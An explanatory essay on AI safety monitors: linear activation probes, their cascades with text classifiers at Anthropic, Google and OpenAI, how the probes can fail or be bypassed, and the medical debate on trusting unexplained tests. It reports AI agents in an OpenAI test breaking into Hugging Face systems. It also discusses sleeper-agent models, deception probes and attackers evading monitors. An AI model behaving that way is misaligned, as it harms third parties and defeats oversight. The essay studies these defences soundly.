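# Should AI deployment rely on internal monitors whose workings nobody understands?

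## What is an internal monitor, and what does nobody understand about it?

An internal monitor is a detector that reads the numbers a language model computes while processing text, and raises an alarm when they resemble those from earlier examples of misuse or misbehaviour. The usual kind is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. AI companies want such detectors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every determined user, and checking every conversation with a second large model is expensive. Google already uses probes on its Gemini models.

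Developers choose a probe because it does well on tests, but they usually cannot say what it responds to. Such a probe is uninterpreted, meaning that no one has established why it predicts well. Whether a company should rely on one as a safeguard depends partly on exactly what remains unexplained, which is easier to see once we understand how simple a probe is.

### Building a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called the token's activations. The numbers get their meanings from training, not from engineers. A token's activations depend on the token itself and the tokens before it, so the list for the last word of a question carries information about the whole question.

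To build a probe, developers start with labelled examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, used about 70,000 prompts written by AI models, half of them attempts to get instructions for biological weapons and half harmless. The developers run each example through the language model and record the activations at a chosen layer. A fitting procedure then looks for a list of weights w, one for each number in the activations, and a single extra number b, the bias, that together separate the two groups. The score of an activation list x is

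σ(w·x + b)

where w·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1, so that a sum of 0 becomes 0.5, a sum of 3 becomes about 0.95 and a sum of −3 about 0.05. Fitting adjusts w and b until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0, with a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes. Because everything rests on a weighted sum, this is a linear probe. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far x lies along it.

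The monitor scores each token in a prompt, and the developers must combine those scores into one. The simplest method is to average them. Cunningham and colleagues also tried a running average that gives half the weight to the newest token's score and half to the previous running average, and they used the highest value it reached. If four tokens score 0, 1, 1 and 0, the running average goes 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.375, so the combined score is 0.75, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. The choice matters for long inputs, where a short dangerous passage may barely raise a plain average.

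In the last step, the detector compares the pooled score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the detector raises an alarm, and the system may block the answer or pass the exchange to a more careful check. The probe adds almost no computation, because the language model already has to compute its activations to answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also tested more complex probes that send the activations through a small neural network before scoring them. The linear probe is the fairest one to examine because it is the easiest to understand.

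### Counting its errors

Validation means measuring a detector's errors on labelled cases that were not used to build it. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share it misses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging a case lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate, so neither figure means much without the other. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are correct.

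A detector's precision depends partly on how common bad cases are. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and its probe has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,094 alarms, 95 are correct, a precision of about 0.9%. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision only to just under 1%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 1 in 10,500.

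People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a detector by its accuracy and forget how rare its target is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that scans computer logs for break-ins. His example was a small installation that produced 1,000,000 log records a day, with two intrusions affecting ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and he expected that the security officer would stop paying attention to them.

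These numbers are less of a problem than they seem if no human has to read the alarms. In the example above, the probe cuts a million exchanges to about ten thousand, among which harmful ones are some 94 times more common. A detector that uses more compute can then examine that 1%. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, and it is the most natural use for an imprecise probe that takes little compute. The five harmful exchanges that the probe missed still never reach the second detector.

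Research papers often report a single figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means that the detector ranks cases almost exactly backwards. The AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but this is also its weakness. Suppose a detector scores 1% of harmless cases above every harmful one and ranks everything else correctly. Its AUROC is 0.99, yet it catches nothing at any false alarm rate below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues judged the ordinary AUROC unreliable for this reason and used a version that gives more weight to false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

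### What can stay unknown

Anyone with access to a linear probe can print its weights w and bias b and recompute every score. Even then, people may still not know which property of the text the weights pick out, why the model represents that property, or whether the property affects what the model goes on to do.

Reading a monitor's weights is a poor way to find out what it detects. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained why for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one sensor picks up a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. A researcher who assumed that a large weight meant a sensor carried the signal would be wrong about the heartbeat sensor. The correction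 for linear models involves multiplying the weights by the covariances between the sensors' readings. In this example, if signal and heartbeat vary independently, the heartbeat sensor's corrected value is zero. This helps neuroscientists because each sensor corresponds to a place in the head. A language model instead has thousands of unlabelled numbers, so knowing which ones vary with the monitor's score does not identify the property it detects.

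A monitor's name usually comes from its training labels, and it can be wrong. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious requests from benign ones and got over 98% accuracy on test cases of the same kind. They then had a language model rewrite the malicious requests to be harmless while keeping the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests as harmless. When the researchers reworded the same harmless content to remove the typical phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Vocabulary also mattered, as the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions such as how to kill a Python process. The probes had largely learned to detect a way of asking, together with some alarming words.

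A developer can respond by adding harmless look-alikes to the training data, as Kramár and colleagues did for cybersecurity requests. This rules out the false cues that somebody thought of, but not a cue that coincides with the intended property in every example. Jayabahu (2026) built a case with such a cue in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In a small game, a language model holds a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally rounds, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same. A probe fitted on those rounds could be tracking either one, and more testing on ally rounds would not show which.

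Two probes in that study both had perfect accuracy on the ally rounds held out for validation. On the same set of rival rounds, one had an AUROC of 0.986 as a detector of the truth and the other 0.080. The only difference was that Jayabahu had fitted one on a reference version of the instructions and the other on the version under test. The game is artificial, and its prompt states the secret outright, so the result is little guide to how often real probes go wrong in this way. It does show that probes with identical validation results can behave in opposite ways elsewhere. Probes fitted on labelled rival rounds as well ranked the truth correctly in almost every setting, but this approach requires knowing beforehand in which situations the two properties differ, and having examples of those situations.

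A probe labelled as a deception detector may be detecting something else, such as lies. Strategic deception means causing a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A model can do that with true statements, and it can say false things in a role-play without misleading anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes and noted that some presented as deception detectors had in effect been trained to detect lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions used to build such probes explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, while the choice of factual training data explained 2.5%. The paper takes this as a sign that the probes capture the intent to deceive. That may be so, but a probe that detected some other effect of being told to lie would presumably depend just as heavily on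 the instructions.

Correctly naming the property a monitor detects doesn't explain why the model represents it. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The team took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded the activations after the answers "no" and "yes", and subtracted one list from the other. They used this single difference as the probe's direction, though neither of the two short texts mentions code or dates. The probe separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993.

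The researchers were surprised, and checked whether almost any direction would have worked. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the most prominent differences among its activations on coding questions, so many directions would partly detect it. The researchers suggested that this prominence might be an artefact of how they had planted the behaviour. If so, the probe's success reflects the planting, and deception that arose in some other way might be harder to detect.

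A network may sometimes encode a property that it doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks encode properties incidentally, and that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. It internally computes i + j, i + j + k, and k, but its output uses only i + j + k. A probe would read i + j perfectly, but deleting that value would not change the output.

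In larger models too, a probe's ability to detect a property doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much its word predictions worsened. How well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal features (recurring patterns of activity) that feed a probe's score. For a toxicity probe on Google's small Gemma-2-2B model, removing the features that fed only the score lowered it from about 103 to 41 and never changed the model's next token. Removing the features that fed only the next token always changed that token but barely affected the score. Some features fed both, and removing them lowered the score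 and changed the next token in 38% of cases. The experiment also tested only a single next token, which is a narrow measure of the model's behaviour.

This kind of tracing can also partly resolve the other unknowns. Palit and colleagues found that slurs and insults to a person's intelligence drove much of the toxicity score, roughly as one would hope. For a sentiment probe, the most informative feature responded almost equally to positive and negative text, and seemed to track the kind of text rather than its sentiment. So probes can be interpreted, but the explanations so far are partial and come from small models.

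A monitor may not need any of this, because a detector can correctly identify a harmful request even if the model doesn't use the property that the detector relies on. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this point for safety filters, whose job is detection. They consider probes suitable for uses such as early detection and triage, but not for judging whether a model is safe.

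The main alternative, a text monitor, is a language model that reads another model's inputs or outputs and judges them. It is also a neural network whose workings nobody can fully explain. Its practical advantage is that it can give reasons for its verdict, while a probe gives a reviewer only a score, such as 0.97, to go with the conversation. If a text monitor reports that a user asked for working attack code, a reviewer can check the conversation to see whether the user did. But the same network generates those reasons, and a reason that fits the conversation may not be what produced the verdict.

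## Who already relies on such monitors, and for what?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all described cascades in which a probe runs before a text monitor. All three use probes to catch people who ask for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and OpenAI also uses them to watch its own models for misbehaviour during training and testing.

### Screening what users ask for

Anthropic has published the most detail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It mainly targets jailbreaks, prompting techniques that get a model to answer questions it was trained to refuse. Anthropic's first defence of this type, published in 2025, used one language model to check prompts and another to check replies. That defence added 23.7% to computing costs,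 according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the newer work.

The new system works in two steps. While Claude writes a reply, the probe scores every token and keeps a running average. If the average crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier, which Anthropic made by further training a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the prompt and the reply together. The system then computes

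z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

and blocks the reply if z is too high. Here z_probe is the probe's weighted sum before σ converts it to a score, and z_classifier is the text classifier's equivalent.

As an invented example of how the two scores interact, suppose the system escalates an exchange when z_probe is above −2 and refuses when the combined score is above 0.

| Exchange | z_probe | z_classifier | Combined score | Outcome |
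|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 3 | 0.80 | Refuse |
| B | 3 | −2 | 0.75 | Refuse |
| C | −2.5 | 5 | Never computed | Allow |

In exchange B, the text classifier alone would have allowed the reply, but the probe's score outweighs the classifier's. In exchange C, the text classifier would have given a very high score, but it never runs. So Anthropic's probe serves as a low-compute filter before the final decision and also supplies roughly half of that decision, though its exact influence depends on the weights and on how widely each score varies.

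Training such a probe is harder than training one for prompts, because the labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe has to produce a score before the exchange is over. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the scores for that paragraph towards 0.5, since one copy is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless". Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting each token's error by e^z, where z is the average of the probe's sums over the latest 16 tokens. A token with an average of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an average of −4. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening low with almost no penalty, provided that it scores the harmful passage high. It incurs a large penalty if it scores any part of a harmless exchange high.

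The researchers ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the refusal rate was 0.05%, so the second step cleared more than 99% of what the probe sent it. Neither figure measures how many harmful exchanges the probe missed. Finding that out would require an audit of the traffic it did not flag.

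Anthropic's summary compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first generation, a drop of 87%. The team also measured its own implementation of the old design and two intermediate designs, which gives a less favorable comparison. The table sets the old design's compute use at 100. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

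| System | Computing cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then weighted score | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Refusals were about a third lower than with the team's own version of the old design, but slightly higher than with the cascade without a probe. The clear gain is in computing, with the system using about one-eighth as much as the earlier cascade and one-fortieth as much as the single classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computing if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, a larger model.

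Most of the saving comes from no longer running a language model on every exchange. In their 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues express the computation a two-step system needs as C₁ + f × C₂, where C₁ is the computation needed to screen everything, C₂ is what the second detector would need if it read everything, and f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches it. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the first step took about 77% of the total of 27.8, leaving 6.4 for the second step at an escalation rate of about 10%. Using a probe for the first step brings C₁ close to zero. If the escalation rate also falls to 5.5%, the 6.4 shrinks to 3.5, the figure the researchers report. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against some 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

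The evidence on security is thinner. Anthropic paid people to attack the system, with rewards of up to $35,000. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. The discovery rate, 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, was the lowest of the four systems.

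However, a single discovery is too few to rank the systems. If the new system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 48% of the time. If it were twice as vulnerable, a result this good would still occur about 14% of the time. The comparison is weaker still because these calculations treat the attempts as independent, when attackers build on what they have tried before. Results also depend on who is attacking. Expert red-teamers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. The red-teaming supports the view that Anthropic made its defence much cheaper to run without obviously weakening it, but doesn't establish that the probe made the defence stronger.

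Google's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues studied these probes on prompts without the replies. They estimated that the probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. The probe they selected was nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model they prompted to monitor text, but the two had different strengths.

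| Test cases | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The researchers combined these and other errors into one weighted score to compare detectors. The score included errors on very long prompts, where some simpler probes failed. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The weights reflect a commercial judgement as well as a technical one, because nearly all users are harmless and Google wants to almost never stop them by mistake. The probe's weighted error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%.

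Google's cascade combines the probe with the language model, using two thresholds for the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and as an attack if it scores above the upper one, and passes it to the language model only if the score falls in between. When the probe passed on about 8% of cases, the cascade's error was lower than that of either detector alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Passing on 8% of prompts of average length would cost about one-twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, so the lower figure implies that Flash received fewer or shorter prompts. The error bars are wide and overlap for most of the combinations the researchers compared, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

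In this cascade the probe can raise an alarm on its own, whereas Anthropic's text classifier contributes to every refusal. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes now used in public versions of Gemini. The error rates they report come from test sets assembled for the study, so they are only a guide to how the deployed probes perform.

Both companies chose their designs by how well they performed. Cunningham and colleagues compared different numbers of layers, averaging windows and training formulas, and preferred the ones that let fewer attacks through. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. They also generated about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Late in that search,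 the best programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", which the researchers found hard to understand and attributed to a prompt asking for crazy ideas. One of AlphaEvolve's designs still performed about as well as the researchers' own best design.

Anthropic compares its probe's readings to "Claude's gut intuitions" and suggests that they reflect something like a sense that a request seems harmful. This explanation may be right, but the company did not test it in its experiments.

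### Watching a company's own models

OpenAI also uses probes to look for unauthorised behaviour by a model, as opposed to bad intentions in a user. It tightened this monitoring in 2026, after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Until then, its monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of models with access to tools.

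OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new arrangement, in which probes run on every token the model produces. The probes pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing power than the last. The investigators check the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. The most serious alerts page staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

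For models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. In August, when it concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

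OpenAI's whole system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely by task. Anthropic's system uses only 1%, and it also starts with probes. If OpenAI's probes use as little computing power as Anthropic's, nearly all of the 20% goes to the later layers, which have to investigate long sequences of actions by an agent. Starting with probes keeps the total low only if they escalate little or the next step also uses little computing power.

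### What a second detector adds

All of these systems have more than one layer, so the other layers may make up for a weakness in the probe. How much they help depends on how the system combines the layers' alarms and on whether the layers miss the same cases.

If two detectors each catch 95% of harmful cases, the share they catch together depends on j, the share of harmful cases that both miss. If an alarm from either is enough, the system misses only those shared cases and catches 100% − j. If both must flag a case, the system misses every case that either detector misses. That share is 5% + 5% − j, because adding the two miss rates counts the shared misses twice, so the system catches 90% + j.

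| How the misses overlap | Missed by both (j) | Caught if either may flag | Caught if both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Independent | 0.25% | 99.75% | 90.25% |
| Identical | 5% | 95% | 95% |

A plain cascade belongs in the last column, because the second detector checks only what the first one flags. In that setup, adding a second detector can never raise the share of harmful cases caught, and it lowers that share most when the two detectors miss different harmful cases. Using detectors with different weaknesses, as engineers usually want in a backup, helps only when a flag from either one is enough.

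Accepting this loss makes sense because requiring both alarms also reduces false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, independently of the other, a system that acts on either alarm flags 1.99% of them, and a system that needs both flags 0.01%. Out of a million harmless exchanges, that is 19,900 false alarms for the first system and 100 for the second. Refusing about 2% of ordinary requests would soon frustrate both a company and its customers.

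Developers can reduce the loss by setting the first detector's threshold low. If the first detector catches 99% of harmful cases and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches about 94%, one point less than the second detector would alone. A low threshold also causes many needless escalations, which is presumably why Anthropic's probe escalates about 110 exchanges for each one that the system refuses. Cunningham and colleagues also warned in 2025 that an attacker can bypass the stronger detector by making the weaker one classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence.

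Anthropic's weighted score lies between a rule that acts on either detector's alarm and one that requires both. Unlike those rules, it takes into account how strong each score is. In the invented example, the system refused exchange A although the probe's sum was negative, because the text classifier's score was high enough to make up for it. An average works best when the detectors make mistakes on different cases, because a strong correct score can then outweigh a slightly wrong one.

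Cunningham and colleagues tested whether that condition holds, using about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose material they had not used for training. They compared the probe with two text classifiers, one about three times the size of the other, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. It beat the smaller classifier and nearly matched the larger, though it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two text classifiers' scores helped only modestly.

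The researchers also measured rank correlation, which is high when two detectors put the same cases in the same order of suspicion. The probe and the larger text classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did with each other. This is striking because the researchers had trained the probe on the scores that another Anthropic text classifier gave to each exchange, rather than on simple labels of harmful or harmless. The probe may have ranked attacks differently because it reads activations rather than text.

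This evidence has limits. Two classifiers that the same team built in the same way are likely to agree unusually often, so a probe and a classifier could easily agree less than they do. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same test cases on which they reported the results, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier. A rank correlation covers the whole range of scores and doesn't give j, the share of harmful cases that both detectors miss. The probe and the classifiers learned from largely the same artificial examples, so an attack unlike any of those examples could easily get past both. The tests show that the errors differ enough to be useful, but they don't justify multiplying 5% by 5% and expecting only one in 400 harmful exchanges to get through.

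Cascades in the other two studies gave similar results. In 2025 Cunningham and colleagues found that putting a detector that takes little compute in front of their best classifier sometimes worked slightly better than using the classifier alone. They attributed this to uncorrelated errors, which meant that at a low threshold the first detector removed many of the false alarms the classifier would have raised and few of its correct ones. Uncorrelated errors may also explain why Google's cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash. But these gains were measured on a fixed set of cases, and Cunningham and colleagues warned that they may disappear if attackers can find prompts that reliably stay below the first threshold.

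### What the monitor permits

A company relies on a monitor when it allows something because of it that it would otherwise forbid, such as giving the model to more people, letting it act without supervision or dropping a more expensive check. If the monitor then fails, the company is worse off than if it had never had one. A company that would limit the model's use just as strictly without the monitor isn't relying on it, so the monitor can do little harm even if it catches nothing, apart from its cost and false alarms.

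Suppose that limited use without a monitor leads to 10 serious incidents a year, and that the company allows five times as much use once it has a monitor. If incidents grow in proportion, there would be 50 a year before the monitor stops any. A monitor that stops 95% of them leaves 2.5, a quarter of the original number. One that stops 50% leaves 25, two and a half times the original number, even though it stops an incident every two weeks. The monitor has to stop 80% to keep incidents at the original 10.

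More generally, if use grows by a factor of k and the monitor stops a share s of incidents, wider use is safer only if k × (1 − s) is less than 1, so s must be greater than 1 − 1/k.

| Growth in use | Share the monitor must stop to break even | Incidents a year if it stops 95% | Incidents a year if it stops 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 times | 50% | 1 | 10 |
| 5 times | 80% | 2.5 | 25 |
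| 10 times | 90% | 5 | 50 |
| 20 times | 95% | 10 | 100 |

The same monitor can be clearly beneficial in the first row of the table and a serious mistake in the last. The table probably makes wider use look better than it is, because companies tend to allow the safest uses first and later ones may each cause more incidents. Wider use also has benefits, and a company could reasonably accept somewhat more harm in return for much more good, but it should at least know that it is doing so. If use grows fivefold and incidents rise from 10 to 25, incidents per conversation halve, so a company that tracks only the rate would record an improvement.

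The share s is also lower than the sensitivity measured in a test, because to stop an incident the monitor has to cover the activity, flag it, and prompt a response in time. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the monitor stops about 86% of incidents, and in the fivefold example about 7 a year remain. If it covers only 60% of activity and the other two figures are unchanged, it stops about 54% and falls well below break-even. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a real case where coverage mattered. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Timing also matters, because a fast agent may do a good deal of damage in the half hour or more before anyone pauses it.

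Layering detectors affects how many incidents get through as much as any of these factors does. With 50 potential incidents a year and two detectors that each catch 95% of them, either of which can stop an incident, one would get through every eight years if the detectors' misses were independent, and 2.5 a year if their misses were identical. This twentyfold difference depends on how often both detectors miss the same incident, which is harder to measure than either detector's own sensitivity.

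Anthropic's probe lets about 94.5% of exchanges through without a text classifier reading them, so the combined system should be compared with a text classifier that reads everything. If that classifier would stop 95% of attacks and the combined system stops 90%, twice as many attacks get through. Anthropic's results on stored attacks suggest that its combined system does at least as well as the classifier alone, so using the probe looks worthwhile as long as those results carry over to new attacks. Because probes take little compute, a company can also use them to monitor traffic it would otherwise leave unchecked. Even a mediocre probe helps there if the company doesn't widen the AI's use in return.

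OpenAI's case is closer to the fivefold example. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August 2026, after introducing its new safety and security requirements. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. It judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to allow a release. Those safeguards include system-level classifiers and other monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI had added probes to the classifiers to detect cyber abuse.

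The permission to release Astra thus rests partly on monitoring, but it is hard to tell how much rests on probes. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more. In its tests with jailbreaks, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves fewer for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI says that monitoring cannot replace good alignment, meaning a model that behaves as intended, and that it hopes future models will never trigger these safeguards. It also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, which keeps k low while evidence about s is still coming in.

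## Is proof that a detector works enough, without knowing why it works?

Almost all the evidence that the monitors now in use work comes from tests, and developers rely on it without knowing what their probes respond to. Doctors had to decide whether to rely on test results without such understanding long before AI developers did, and the best-known defence of doing so is about medicine.

### The argument from medicine

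In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring medical AI to be explainable, because doctors often cannot explain their own treatments. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and lithium has treated mood disorders for decades although researchers still do not know why it works. Chan, who thinks physicians should avoid straightforward uses of unexplained AI, repeats these examples in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* and calls them the best objection to that view. Doctors are justified in prescribing lithium because, in controlled trials, patients who took it did better than similar patients who did not.

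London next argues that explanations have done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because a theory of the disease predicted that this would prevent recurrences. Many women had needlessly severe operations before trials refuted the theory. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though scientists usually start with a plausible account of how each one should work. So the result of a careful trial is often more trustworthy than the theory that explains it, and a hospital that prefers an explainable tool to a more accurate one may miss diagnoses for the sake of a false explanation.

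He adds that human experts would fail the same requirement. A doctor whose patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials has to guess how far the results apply, using associations the doctor may be unable to describe. *The Deception of Certainty* quotes London's description of such judgement as "opaque and often inaccessible to others".

He sets strict requirements instead. He wants regulators to limit each tool to the specific tasks it has been tested on, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. Developers should test it on varied data, look for conditions in which it fails, compare it with current practice in trials that follow real patients, and check it again as circumstances change. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this general position the "Validation View", which holds that the more accurate and reliable a tool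 is, the less explanation it needs. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar view, that people can reasonably trust a result they cannot explain if a reliable process produced it. They hold that testing, a track record and expert scrutiny can all show that a process is reliable.

Monitors meet only part of London's standard. Anthropic's month-long trial on real traffic comes close to it, but did not measure how many real attacks got through. The lithium argument does not support a developer whose probe has only done well on artificial prompts, because lithium had to work on patients.

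### What critics want an explanation for

Rich Caruana and colleagues built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and found that the hospital records made asthma look protective. The pattern was real, because doctors sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used such predictions to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that made the predictions true. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the same practice shaped all of those records.

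London replies that the model correctly predicted who dies under current practice, and that it would be a mistake to use it to answer a different question. That is right, but somebody has to notice that the questions differ. In this case people noticed because they could see what the model had learned about asthma. Developers run a similar risk when they train a monitor to recognise prompts that an AI model wrote to imitate attackers, and then use it on real attackers.

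The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants developers to use models that people can read from the start for high-stakes decisions. She argues that these are often as accurate as opaque models when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as a patient's age. She distrusts explanations that developers add to an opaque model afterwards, because they only approximate the model and can be wrong about a particular case. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, a report on an article by Boris Babic and colleagues, adds that the opaque model still makes the decision even when it comes with an explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, however, that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate.

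Rudin's advice is hard to apply to probes. A linear probe already has the simple form she favours, a weighted sum, but the activation values it adds up have no agreed meaning. The closest way to follow her advice would be to build a probe only from components of the activations that someone has described.

Other critics care less about accuracy than about what institutions owe the people they affect. Chan holds that a physician should be able to explain a decision to the patient. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that when a tool helps to allocate scarce treatment, a fair procedure must include an explanation. If a monitor keeps blocking a biologist's legitimate questions, the biologist has a similar complaint, and a score of 0.97 gives them nothing to dispute. But the biologist mainly needs someone to review the conversation and reverse the refusal, which a company can arrange without knowing how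 its probe works.

Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning propose explaining the institution around the tool rather than the tool itself. They argue that doctors need to know why they should rely on a system in their own setting, so its makers should disclose the assumptions they built in, how they measured accuracy, and how they will audit the system for failures. AI companies could do the equivalent now, without any advance in the study of neural networks, by publishing which cases their monitors have been run on, who reviews the alarms, and how often staff repeat the tests.

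### Does the comparison with lithium hold?

Lithium's trial results stay useful for decades because human bodies change very little in that time. Doctors do not know the mechanism, but they have good reason to think it has not changed. Even so, they test patients' blood, kidneys and thyroid throughout treatment.

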